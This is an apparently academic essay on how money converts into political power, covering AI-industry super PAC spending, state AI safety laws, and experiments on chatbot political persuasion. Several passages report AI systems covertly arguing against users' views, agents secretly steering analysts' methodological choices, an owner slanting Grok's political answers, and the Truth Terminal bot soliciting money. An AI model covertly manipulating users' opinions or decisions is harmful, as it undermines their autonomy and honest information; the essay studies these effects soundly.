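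The three political scientists concluded that most donations aren't investments. Individuals gave most of the money, usually in modest amounts, and they gave more when their incomes rose, much as they would to a church or a football club. They also reviewed about 40 earlier studies of whether donations change how members of Congress vote. In three-quarters of the tests, donations had no statistically significant effect or one in the wrong direction. When Ansolabehere and his colleagues compared the same legislators over time, which removes fixed differences in outlook, the apparent effect of donations on votes largely disappeared.

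This is good evidence against the idea that a cheque buys a vote on a bill, but it has limits. In 2003 the law capped what a donor could give to a candidate, and the Supreme Court had not yet allowed corporations to spend without limit, as it did in *Citizens United* (2010). The evidence therefore may not apply to an $8 million attack on one state legislator. The work also concentrated on final votes, but much of what happens to a bill happens earlier. Richard Hall and Frank Wayman found in 1990 that donations were associated more with how hard members of House committees worked on a bill than with how they voted on it. Threatening to spend can also be enough to influence a law, so low spending doesn't prove low influence.

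Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on election spending, argues instead that big donors shape who can run, who wins and what winners do, and that the AI industry is copying the crypto industry. The crypto group Fairshake spent heavily in 2024 on friendly candidates of both parties, and in 2025 Congress passed a law the industry wanted on stablecoins, digital currencies tied to the dollar. The spending may have helped, but Trump had also promised to support crypto and his party had taken control of Congress. The AI industry has had less success with its main federal goal, blocking state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, and by the following summer several more Republican attempts to override them had failed.

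### Access to officials

Evidence that money buys meetings is much stronger, because Kalla and Broockman tested it with a randomised experiment. In 2013 a liberal campaign group asked 191 congressional offices to meet members of the group who lived in the district and discuss a bill. All the attendees had given money to political campaigns, but the group described them as local donors to only 64 of the offices, chosen at random. It told the other 127 that they were local constituents.

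| Who agreed to attend | Told "constituents" (127 offices) | Told "donors" (64 offices) | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% | 0.10 |
| Any senior official | 5.5% | 18.8% | 0.13 |

The request was otherwise the same, so any difference beyond chance came from the word "donor". The percentages come from small numbers, since 12.5% of 64 is eight offices and 2.4% of 127 is three, and the true ratio could be well above or below fivefold. Even among donors, more than four-fifths did not meet a senior official. These were also ordinary donors, so the experiment does not directly estimate how much access someone who has given $25 million would get.

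A meeting doesn't guarantee that an office will change its position, and the experiment didn't measure whether any did. Access probably matters most on technical questions. A legislator who hears from three companies and no critics about how to define a "frontier model" may adopt the companies' definition without realizing there were others.

The distribution of AI money suggests that some donors want access more than they want to decide elections. In Citation Needed's list, Donald Trump has the most support from AI sources of any politician, at $42 million, although he wasn't on the ballot. Part of that money could still have helped other Republicans win votes, since MAGA Inc.'s *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) shows that the pro-Trump super PAC spent $471 million in 2026. Campaign Legal Center also notes that AI companies and executives were among the many donors to Trump's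 inauguration in January 2025, when the election was over and their money could buy only his goodwill.

### Whose preferences become law

If access and votes amount to power over policy, laws should follow the wishes of people with money. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tested this in 2014 with 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking whether people favoured a specific change in national policy. For each change, they estimated support among people at the median income and at the 90th percentile, scored the positions of 43 powerful interest groups, and checked whether the government adopted it within four years.

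The preferences of middle-income people predicted policy fairly well on their own, but their effect fell almost to zero once the model also included the preferences of affluent people and interest groups. The government adopted about 18% of the changes that one in five affluent people favoured and about 45% of those that four in five favoured. Gilens and Page concluded that ordinary citizens mostly get what they want when richer people want it too, which in Barry's terms makes them lucky rather than powerful.

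In 2017, Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien used the same data to count how often the middle and the affluent disagreed. Majorities of both groups wanted the same thing on 1,594 of the 1,779 questions, or 90%. On the other 185, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. If a coin flip had decided each of those questions, the affluent would have done at least this well about one time in five. In another critique, Omar Bashir showed that a model of this kind can yield an estimate of almost no influence for average citizens even when they have some, because the two groups' opinions are so closely correlated.

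Gilens and Page replied that counting majorities throws away information. If 51% of the affluent and 49% of the middle favour a bill, it is counted as a conflict, although the two groups hardly differ. The complaint is fair, but it also shows that the data contain little information about real conflicts between them. The original result is therefore weaker evidence of rule by the rich than its fame suggests, but the reanalysis doesn't show that the middle has equal power.

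Neither analysis measured political spending. The 90th percentile was a household income of roughly $146,000 in 2012 dollars, which two teachers could earn together in some cities. Affluent people might get the policies they want because they vote more or because legislators live similar lives, so the findings can't be extended to four donors who gave $75 million. The interest-group result is closer to evidence that money buys policy, since organised groups still had a clear effect after Gilens and Page accounted for both sets of citizens. But their index included both industries and groups with many members, who can supply votes and volunteers as well as money.

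### Silence from frightened legislators

Data sets of proposed laws omit the laws that legislators were too afraid to propose. WYSU (2026) quotes Bores's concession speech, in which he accused AI "oligarchs" of trying to make people afraid to stand up to them. Leading the Future's conduct gives his accusation some support. By the time the network spent most of its money against Bores, New York had already weakened the RAISE Act, and the network supported the final version. Spending $8.2 million couldn't improve a law the network already accepted, but it could keep Bores out of Congress and warn other legislators.

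A group can also gain influence by making legislators fear its spending, and a threat that works costs little. The main committee still had $23.8 million in mid-October, and a legislator considering an AI bill for 2027 might take that balance into account even if the network never spends it. Spending records would then understate the network's influence, and a large reserve would be a better sign of it.

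California was an early test. Leading the Future launched in late August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, and Meta was forming a super PAC for California politics at about the same time. The state legislature passed SB 53, an AI safety bill by state senator Scott Wiener, on 13 September, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September. The threat of spending was new and the bill was nearly finished, so its passage shows only that money on that scale didn't frighten legislators into dropping a popular bill at the last moment.

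The two authors' later campaigns are more informative. Wiener, like Bores, ran for Congress in 2026, but Leading the Future spent almost nothing to oppose him. The $8.2 million it spent against Bores was essentially all its spending against any candidate. Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener, who was leading when TechCrunch reported the results. A legislator who looked at both cases would conclude that writing an AI law might bring an expensive attack or none, and that an attack would probably attract money for the defence, which should weaken the deterrent.

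Other politicians didn't go quiet either. Carson told CNBC in July that he was seeing more AI bills introduced. Manny Rutinel, who had pushed for AI rules in Colorado's legislature, campaigned for Congress on that record and won. But these are examples of people who spoke, and a researcher needs to find those who stayed silent. One way is to compare state legislators who plan to run for Congress, and so have reason to fear a national super PAC, with colleagues who have no such plans. Suppose each group introduced 60 AI bills in the year before August 2025. If those planning to run introduced 45 the following year and the others introduced 70, fear might explain up to 25 missing bills. The comparison wouldn't detect bills that legislators had softened before introducing them.

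### The wording of two laws

Companies have had more success in changing AI laws than in stopping them. SB 53 followed SB 1047, another bill by Wiener, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments in a letter, and Wiener accepted several, dropping a proposed state agency and narrowing the attorney general's power to sue before harm had occurred. The legislature passed the amended bill, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them.

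Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and Wiener based SB 53 largely on their report. The bill requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. A version from the summer of 2025 would also have required independent audits from 2030. Legislators removed the audit requirement shortly before the final vote, and Anthropic endorsed the bill that month.

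New York took a similar path in less time. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, two months before Leading the Future was formed. Governor Kathy Hochul would sign it only if legislators agreed to amendments bringing it closer to California's law. She announced her signature on 19 December 2025, and the amending law followed on 27 March 2026.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, amended |
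|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty of developers | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | Publish and follow a safety framework | Don't release a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish and follow a safety framework |
| Time allowed to report a safety incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, if harm resulted | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |

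In both states, a duty to avoid dangerous outcomes became a duty to publish and follow a plan, as the industry wanted. Campaign money is a poor explanation for the Californian case, since Newsom vetoed SB 1047 almost a year before the AI super PACs appeared. Lobbying and expertise explain it better, together with the advantage Lindblom described. A governor who worries that AI companies might leave has a reason to listen to them even without donations, and Newsom pointed out in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

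The New York case is more ambiguous. Leading the Future named Bores as its first target in November 2025, and Hochul pressed for her changes in December, with her own re-election campaign ahead. But Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that month, which gave her another reason to avoid a fight, and California's recent law offered wording that companies could accept. If Hochul had simply wanted to match California, she might have accepted its 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. The final law kept New York's 72-hour deadline, so the companies didn't get everything they wanted, and the legislators who bargained with her still had some power.

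A researcher could separate these causes by following each clause through the drafts and comparing it with the letters and amendments that companies and their critics submitted. If legislators adopted Anthropic's language as often as that of a university department with the same expertise and no money, expertise would be the more likely explanation. If companies that donated got their wording adopted more often than equally expert companies that didn't, money would look more important. Lobbyists also make requests in private meetings, so some requests wouldn't appear in the written record, and it would be hard to tell whether lobbyists succeeded because they had access or because their arguments were persuasive.

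The value of the new wording is also hard to express in money. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came to about $1 million every eight minutes, so New York's original maximum fine of $10 million for a first violation would have cost it less than an hour and a half of sales. Cutting that fine to $1 million hardly matters to a company that size. The larger gain was the removal of a rule that could have kept a dangerous model off the market, and the value of that removal depends on how dangerous future models turn out to be.

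## Whether AI systems can change minds without money

A campaign has to pay for an audience for its advertisements, but a popular chatbot already has one, and its users usually start the conversation. If the chatbot changes their opinions, the change costs its owner very little and doesn't appear in any campaign's accounts. Randomised experiments show that chatbots can shift the opinions of people who agree to discuss politics with them. It is much less clear how often they do so in everyday use.

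### What one conversation can do

*Science* and *Nature* each published a large study of political persuasion by chatbots in December 2025. In the *Science* study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked 76,977 UK adults to rate their agreement with a political statement, discuss it for about nine minutes with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and rate it again. The conversations moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation. They were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

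The models persuaded mainly by supplying information. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of opinion change, while information about the user added less than one point in total. But when the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%.

The researchers also tried to make a small, cheap open model more persuasive. A second model scored at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the reply with the highest score was sent. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, as large as that of one version of GPT-4o. However, the scoring model was itself an adapted GPT-4o, so the improvement still depended on an expensive model.

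*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested whether chatbots could change support for candidates, which is usually harder to change than opinions on policy. More than 2,000 Americans talked to a chatbot randomly assigned to favour either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. In about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements in the two previous elections, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. AFP's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports shifts of up to 10 points in Canada and Poland. About one participant in 25 changed their voting intention in the United States, and about one in ten in the other two countries.

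AI chatbots did better against campaign advertisements in a 2026 study than in a 2025 one. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that chatbots were about as persuasive as a teacher's three-minute video and, in a second experiment, as real campaign advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than the advertisements.

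Live human persuaders are a harder test than advertisements because they can respond to what people say. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and 19 professional canvassers, who approach strangers for campaigns and charities. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win £1,000. The AI systems were still more persuasive. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

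Much of this advantage came from speed. The AI systems averaged 294 words a reply and took under a second, while the debaters needed about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human speed and length, they only tied with debaters who had trained against them. The contest also took place entirely in text, which suits a language model better than someone who normally works door to door.

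| Experiment | Comparison | Effect straight afterwards | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 (76,977 people) | No persuasive conversation | 9.4 points | 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect after one month |
| Lin and colleagues, American study (over 2,000) | Random choice between pro-Harris and pro-Trump chatbots | 3.9 points among likely Trump voters | About a third after one month |
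| Chen and colleagues, 2025, first experiment (5,198) | Unrelated video | About 13 points | About 5 points after five weeks |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, opinions (4,055) | Chat about a non-political topic | AI 12.9 points, debaters 8.3, canvassers 6.9 | AI 1.9 points, humans 0.4, after 5–10 months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, donations (2,888) | Chat about a non-political topic | AI 21.3p of a £1 bonus, canvassers 6.6p | Nothing detectable after about 4.5 months |

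### Eight weeks of covert argument

In these experiments, researchers paid people to have a political conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups and gave each person a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups had an unmodified chatbot, and one of them also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

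Eight weeks of covert argument by the chatbot moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and one open conversation moved it by 21, which makes Dahl's M 0.01 and 0.21 respectively. The most likely reason for the difference is that few users say much about economic policy while asking for recipes or help with an email, though covert arguments may also be weaker. Both explanations would apply outside the experiment, so it doesn't matter much which is right when estimating ordinary influence.

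Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026) similarly concludes in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI systems can out-debate people but "can't make you listen". The Velez study is the best evidence so far against large covert influence on settled political opinions, but it covers only one policy and two months. It can't rule out the slow shaping of what people want, which Lukes had in mind, and a shift of 1 point could matter if it happened on many subjects at once.

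### Who listens

Chen and colleagues tested how hard it is to get people to talk to a political chatbot by advertising one on Meta's platforms. One version of the advertisement offered $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw that version, 73 (less than 1%) wrote at least two messages. A chatbot that can influence only the people who choose to talk to it will miss most of the people a campaign wants to reach.

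But some people ask chatbots for political help without being prompted by an advertisement. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. The chatbot declined to tell him how to vote but offered to compare the candidates on criteria he chose. Several voters used chatbots for minor races that get little news coverage. Voters know least about those races, so a slightly slanted answer could have more effect there than in a Senate race.

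People are also more open to influence when they want help with a decision. In an experiment reported in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was plainly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of good choices by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30.

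AI systems can sway experts too. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* describes an experiment by Anthropic in which 50 professional analysts used Claude Code to evaluate a farm advice programme. At four points, they had to choose between two defensible methods. A coin toss had secretly determined which method each analyst's AI agent favoured. Analysts who already had a preference abandoned it 60% of the time when the agent opposed it and 6% when the agent agreed, which makes M 0.54. Just over half thought the final recommendation was more their own than the agent's.

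Anthropic had strengthened the agents' preferences to make the effect measurable, so everyday effects may be smaller. The gap between 0.54 and 0.01 is still large. The analysts had to choose between two reasonable methods on a technical question that day, whereas nobody in the eight-week experiment needed to reconsider an economic policy. If this explains the gap, AI may have more influence through the reports that officials and managers read than through arguments with voters, and election surveys would not measure that influence.

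### Whether the effect lasts and changes behaviour

The table suggests that over a third of the effect remains after a month and about a seventh after most of a year. A conversation the night before an election therefore matters far more than the same conversation months earlier. Human persuaders did no better in the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, where their effect was undetectable by the follow-up. Repetition might sustain the effect, but the eight-week experiment gives little reason to expect this from covert remarks.

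A changed opinion doesn't always lead to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested this on 14,779 people and reports that conversations with AI raised the share who signed a petition by 19.7 percentage points. But the conversations that changed opinions most did not reliably change behaviour most. Someone can sign a petition they already agreed with, or accept an argument and do nothing about it. Opinion surveys can therefore overstate or understate an AI system's influence on behaviour.

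For *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans and randomly assigned some of them to discuss inflation with an AI assistant for up to five minutes. The assistant generally advised them to cut back on spending. The advice changed how their inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but it had little effect on their uncertainty or their grasp of the economics, so a survey of beliefs would have missed most of the influence.

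### Whether rival systems cancel out

If two equally persuasive chatbots reach the same voters and argue for opposite sides, their effects on the vote should roughly cancel. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. In the study, language models argued for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models could substantially raise or lower belief, and later corrections reversed the increases.

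However, the effects cancel only if each side has a model that will argue for it. GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote the conspiracies. That was good in this case, but a similar refusal on a contested tax policy would leave one side without its best persuader. Models also differ in skill. Chen and colleagues found in 2026 that Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. If one side's model moves opinion by 12 points and the other's by 8, the first side keeps a 4-point advantage.

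An AI system can also push people's opinions further apart without changing the average. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports an audit in which 160 users in five states asked their own ChatGPT accounts the same questions with memory of earlier conversations on and off. With memory on, an answer was at least one point closer to the user's party on a seven-point scale 19% of the time, and at least one point further away 14% of the time. A slant of this kind could make Democrats and Republicans more confident without changing who wins. However, the slant was small, and the audit measured ChatGPT's answers, not their effect on users.

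### From an experiment to an electorate

A rough calculation can combine these points:

votes changed = voters × reach × take-up × effect

Reach is the share of voters who use chatbots for election information. Take-up is the share of those users who ask something that invites persuasion, such as how to choose between candidates. The effect is the change in their chance of voting for the favoured candidate.

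The surveys disagree widely about reach. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) put it at 8% of adults in mid-October, and 40% of those users wanted suggestions for how to vote. A survey by the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center, which CITP Blog cites, put reach at 40%. The wording of the question may explain much of the difference. For an electorate of one million, the results are:

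| Assumptions | Reach | Take-up | Effect | Votes changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few users, covert argument | 8% | 40% | 1 point | 320 |
| Few users, open persuasion | 8% | 40% | 4 points | 1,280 |
| Many users, open persuasion | 40% | 40% | 4 points | 6,400 |

The 4-point figure comes from the *Nature* study, in which one American in 25 changed their voting intention, and the 1-point figure comes from the covert chatbot. Applying them to an election is an extrapolation, since the first is based on intentions measured straight after a conversation and the second concerned a policy. If the conversations took place a month before the election and only a third of the effect remained, the last figure would fall from 6,400 to about 2,100.

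Each vote that switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so 6,400 switched votes per million would change it by 1.28 percentage points. Most elections are decided by more than that, but George W. Bush won Florida in 2000 by 537 votes out of about six million. In an electorate of that size, even the rate in the lowest row, 320 votes per million, would mean 1,920 switched votes and a change of 3,840 in the margin.

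Every row also assumes that all chatbots favour the same candidate, which did not happen in 2026. In the audit, ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote. The table therefore estimates what chatbot owners could do if they acted together, and one owner with half the users could do about half as much. The table also leaves out people who never open a chatbot but read AI summaries above their search results, which 65% of Americans say they see at least sometimes.

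### Whose influence it is

The owner of a widely used model can change its answers for everyone at once. In July 2025, a user of X asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Grok named misinformation and disinformation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and by the next day Grok's answer was low fertility rates, a long-standing concern of his. *The New York Times*, which documented the case that September, put a set of political questions to successive versions of Grok and found that xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, although some, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left.

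The change in that answer is Musk's influence on Grok. Any resulting change in users' opinions would also be partly his, because they would have read something else if he hadn't intervened. Nobody measured the effect on users, and it may be small, since Grok came last in the persuasion ranking. Musk changed the answer by editing a few instructions, without an advertising budget, but he had already spent a great deal to own the model and the platform on which people used it.

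Credit is harder to assign when an owner changes a model for other reasons. In the *Science* study, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and a larger share of its claims were false. OpenAI may not have intended either change. If a campaign used the newer version, the extra 3.5 points would come from OpenAI's training, but the campaign would have chosen what to argue for.

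Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI suppliers could gain power even if both sides of a dispute had equal access to the best models, because suppliers decide which positions their models will defend. The Pentagon had a similar worry about Anthropic.

Telling users that a chatbot's owner has an interest in their choice doesn't reliably protect them. In the fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues, the chatbot was just as influential when participants knew that it came from a bank with such an interest. Warnings about political bias work somewhat better. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT, and a message that it was biased against their party reduced its persuasion by 28%. Because the chatbot was correcting an error, the warning also helped preserve some mistaken beliefs.

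### What the same change would cost

An economist might reply that unpaid influence still has a price, the amount a rival would have to spend to produce the same change. Chen and colleagues provide a starting point by estimating the cost of persuading one voter. They assumed that showing an advertisement to 1,000 people costs $50 and permanently persuades 0.05% of them, which works out to $100 per persuaded voter. For chatbots, they paid $3.68 per conversation in advertising and computing and assumed that 5% of the people who talked would stay persuaded, which makes the cost $74 per persuaded voter. Paying people to talk reduced this to between $48 and $53.

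The comparison depends heavily on how much of an effect measured in an experiment is assumed to carry over to real life. The 0.05% for the advertisement is 1% of its lasting effect in the survey experiment, because Chen and colleagues used the lowest of 12 expert estimates. They didn't discount the chatbot's effect at all. With the median expert's estimate of 14%, the advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. Applying the same discount to the chatbot would raise its price from $74 to about $530. The comparison therefore doesn't establish which is cheaper, and neither price is precise enough to use as an exchange rate between money and opinion.

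Canvassing gives a clearer result, because Hackenburg and colleagues measured AI and human canvassers in the same way. They paid canvassers £140 an hour, or about £33 for a 14-minute conversation, and participants about £2.80 for the same time. If computing costs 4p a conversation, moving the average opinion of 1,000 people by one point costs about £220 with AI and £5,100 with canvassers, including participants' pay. Canvassers outside the study earn far less. At £15 an hour, the same change would cost about £900, four times as much as with AI.

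The 6,400 votes in the last row of the table would be worth $640,000 at $100 each, or about $46,000 at $7. The economist's reply has some merit, because if a chatbot's influence on an election is worth less than a million dollars per million voters, a wealthy opponent could match it and a regulator could compare it with other campaign activity. The price also shows who gains most from cheap persuasion, since a small charity that could never pay canvassers might afford a chatbot.

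The reply is weak because somebody has to measure the influence before they can price it. The $640,000 is calculated from the 6,400 votes, and someone who looked only at an owner's wealth or spending would find neither figure. Spending can also overstate influence. KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that at least $187 million was spent on AI-made advertisements in the midterms, over 90% of it for Republicans, many of whom lost. Strategists thought the advertisements had not swayed voters, though this is their judgement rather than an experimental result.

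Using a price to measure influence also works only if the same influence is for sale. A rival can buy more advertisements, but can't easily buy a place in the conversation when an analyst is choosing a method or a voter is asking about an obscure judge, so advertising prices are a poor measure of influence there. In 2026, AI agents also affected outside computer systems without spending money, and the price of changing a voter's mind doesn't measure those effects at all.

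Prices also fall as AI improves. If chatbots became the normal way to campaign and reduced the cost of persuading a voter from $100 to $10, the same 6,400 votes would be worth $64,000, although just as many people would have changed their minds.

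## How institutions turn money, attention and office into one another

Even a reliable price for a persuaded voter would not fully describe conversion, the use of one form of power to obtain another, because laws and customs also determine who may make an exchange and whether they can undo it. Social scientists know mostly local rules, which differ between countries and change over time, rather than the general laws that Russell hoped for.

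### Gates, rates and losses

Until 1871 the British army openly sold officers' commissions at official prices. An infantry major paid £1,300 to become a lieutenant-colonel, the difference between £3,200 for his present rank and £4,500 for the next. He also had to pass a gate, meaning a rule about who may convert money into office. He normally had to hold the rank below and have the commander-in-chief's approval. The conversion rate was the price, which in practice varied with demand. Lord Cardigan, who later led the Charge of the Light Brigade, reputedly paid about £40,000 for a cavalry command officially priced at £6,175.

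Loss is the value that disappears during an exchange or afterwards. An officer who retired could turn his commission back into money by selling it to the next man, but if he died in battle, his family usually lost its whole value. While commissions were for sale, an officer's fortune was a fair guide to how high he could rise. After the government abolished the sale, a rich family could no longer buy a rank, though it could still pay for schooling that helped a son pass the examinations.

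### Bourdieu on disguised exchange

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu studied such indirect exchanges. In "The Forms of Capital" (1986), he distinguished economic capital, which people can turn into money at once, from cultural capital, such as skills and qualifications, and social capital, the help people can expect from those they know. Converting money into cultural capital takes a lot of time, because parents can pay for lessons but the child has to do the learning. Bourdieu compared this to getting a suntan, which nobody can do for someone else.

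Some favours are available only to people who have kept up a relationship for years, apparently for its own sake. They can't demand a return for their presents and attention without spoiling the relationship, and they may never get one. Bourdieu concluded that the better people disguise the economic side of an exchange, the more they risk losing. Political donors face the same risk, because a politician can forget a gift. A bribe has definite terms but can lead to prison.

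Bourdieu's account of capital only partly supports measuring everything in money. He thought economic capital was at the root of the other forms, but that nobody could fully reduce them to it, because they work best when people don't see the money behind them. A professor, for example, loses authority if colleagues learn that a rich relative paid for the professorship.

AI could change the rates at which, in Bourdieu's account, one form of capital converts into another. A person can keep up a few hundred friendships at most, but a companion chatbot can talk to a million people every evening. If its users trust it as they would a friend, its owner gains something like social capital without spending years on each relationship. Users might stop trusting the chatbot if they learned that somebody pays for its recommendations, but the fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues gives little reason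 to expect this.

### Exchanges a society forbids

In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the American political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that some goods should not be convertible into others, because each kind of good has its own proper grounds for distribution. Medical care, for example, should go to people who are sick, and offices to people who are qualified. He objected less to some people being rich than to money becoming dominant, so that whoever has it can also get verdicts, offices and honours.

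Michael Walzer's *Spheres of Justice* lists 14 "blocked exchanges", things that Americans do not allow money to buy, at least officially. One is exemption from military service, which the public came to reject as something money could buy. Under the draft law of 1863, a man called up for the Civil War could pay $300 to avoid serving. Riots broke out in New York that summer, and Congress largely withdrew the option a year later.

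Democracies forbid people to sell their votes, and the secret ballot makes the ban effective because a buyer can't check how the seller voted. Suppose a buyer secretly pays 100 voters $50 each, and only ten of them vote differently as a result. The buyer has still turned money into votes, but each changed vote has cost $500 instead of $50.

Walzer applied the same reasoning to ownership. In the 1880s the manufacturer George Pullman built a town near Chicago for the workers who made his railway carriages. His company owned the houses, the shops and the church, so Pullman could set rules for residents who had never elected him. In 1898 the Supreme Court of Illinois ordered the company to sell the property it did not need for manufacturing. Walzer agreed with the judges that owning a factory does not give anyone the right to govern a town.

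The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that people disagree about what goods mean, so shared meanings can't settle the hard cases. This is a bigger problem for new goods. Almost everyone agrees that a judge's verdict should not be for sale, but there is no such agreement about a chatbot's recommendation. A company might compare it to shelf space, which supermarkets sell, while a user might compare it to a doctor's advice. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, promoting the sponsored titles would be acceptable on the first view and close to corruption on the second.

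Money is likely to be a better measure of power in a corrupt society than in a well-governed one. As a country gets better at preventing the sale of court verdicts and public offices, we can learn less about who governs it from a list of its richest people.

### Four common routes

Most conversions that matter for AI companies are legal, at least in part. The table compares four of them.

| Route | Gate | Rate | Loss | Can the holder reverse it? |
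|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share ownership to corporate control | The shares must carry votes | Jumps when an owner passes half the votes | Any premium over the market price | Usually, by selling the shares |
| Procurement to dependence | Tender rules and security checks | Rises with the buyer's cost of switching | Discounts given to win the contract | Partly, by charging more until the buyer leaves |
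| Office to wealth | Rules on bribery, outside jobs and lobbying | Depends on the person and their contacts | Reputation, and sometimes liberty | Seldom, because money can't openly buy the office back |
| Fame to funds | Control of the account, and an audience willing to pay | Swings with fashion | Credibility, if followers feel cheated | Partly, since advertising buys attention but not trust |

The value of a share to someone seeking control depends on how many they already own. Suppose a company has 100 shares with one vote each, and each costs $1 million. An investor who goes from 49 shares to 51 spends $2 million and gains control of the company, which the first $49 million didn't guarantee. In other companies, an investor can't gain control this way. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta with about 13% of the shares, and the shares that Snap sold to the public in 2017 carry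 no votes.

Selling to a government can make it dependent on a supplier long before the supplier earns much revenue from it. In August 2025, OpenAI offered US federal agencies a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency. Suppose 10,000 employees at one agency build their routines around it, and moving to another product would cost $500 per person in retraining and lost time. After earning $1 from the agency in the first year, OpenAI could then charge up to $5 million more than an equally good rival before the agency would save money by switching.

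Andrew Eggers and Jens Hainmueller (2009) estimated how much political office increased wealth by comparing the estates of British politicians who narrowly won a seat in Parliament between 1950 and 1970 with those of candidates who narrowly lost. Winning almost doubled the wealth of Conservatives, largely through outside jobs such as company directorships, but had no detectable effect for Labour members. Eggers and Hainmueller suggest that the parties differed because trade unions had enough control over Labour members to stop them from selling their services elsewhere.

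Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen (2012) studied lobbyists who had once worked for a United States senator, and found that the revenue these lobbyists generated fell by 24% when the senator left office. The lobbyists still had their skills and their knowledge of Congress, so the drop is a reasonable estimate of what access to the senator had been worth to clients. It also shows that a lobbyist can't store this kind of power and ought to convert it into money while the senator is still in office.

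### Truth Terminal

The chatbot account Truth Terminal turned attention into money without holding any office or selling a product. Walker (2025), in *An AI became a crypto millionaire*, describes its creator, Andy Ayrey, as a performance artist and independent researcher from New Zealand. Lazar (2024), in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent*, explains that Ayrey adapted one of Meta's open Llama models by training it on his conversations with Claude Opus. The account began posting on X in June 2024 and repeatedly posted about a joke religion based on an obscene internet picture.

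In July the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen noticed the bot's posts. The bot asked him for money to pay for equipment, technical support and a salary for Ayrey. According to Ayrey, Andreessen first checked privately that the bot was autonomous, then sent about $50,000 in Bitcoin with no conditions. After the gift, the bot wrote in a text quoted by the Daily Dot that it had 8,500 followers, so the gift came to about $6 per follower. Andreessen's later gifts to Leading the Future were 500 times as large as his gift to the bot.

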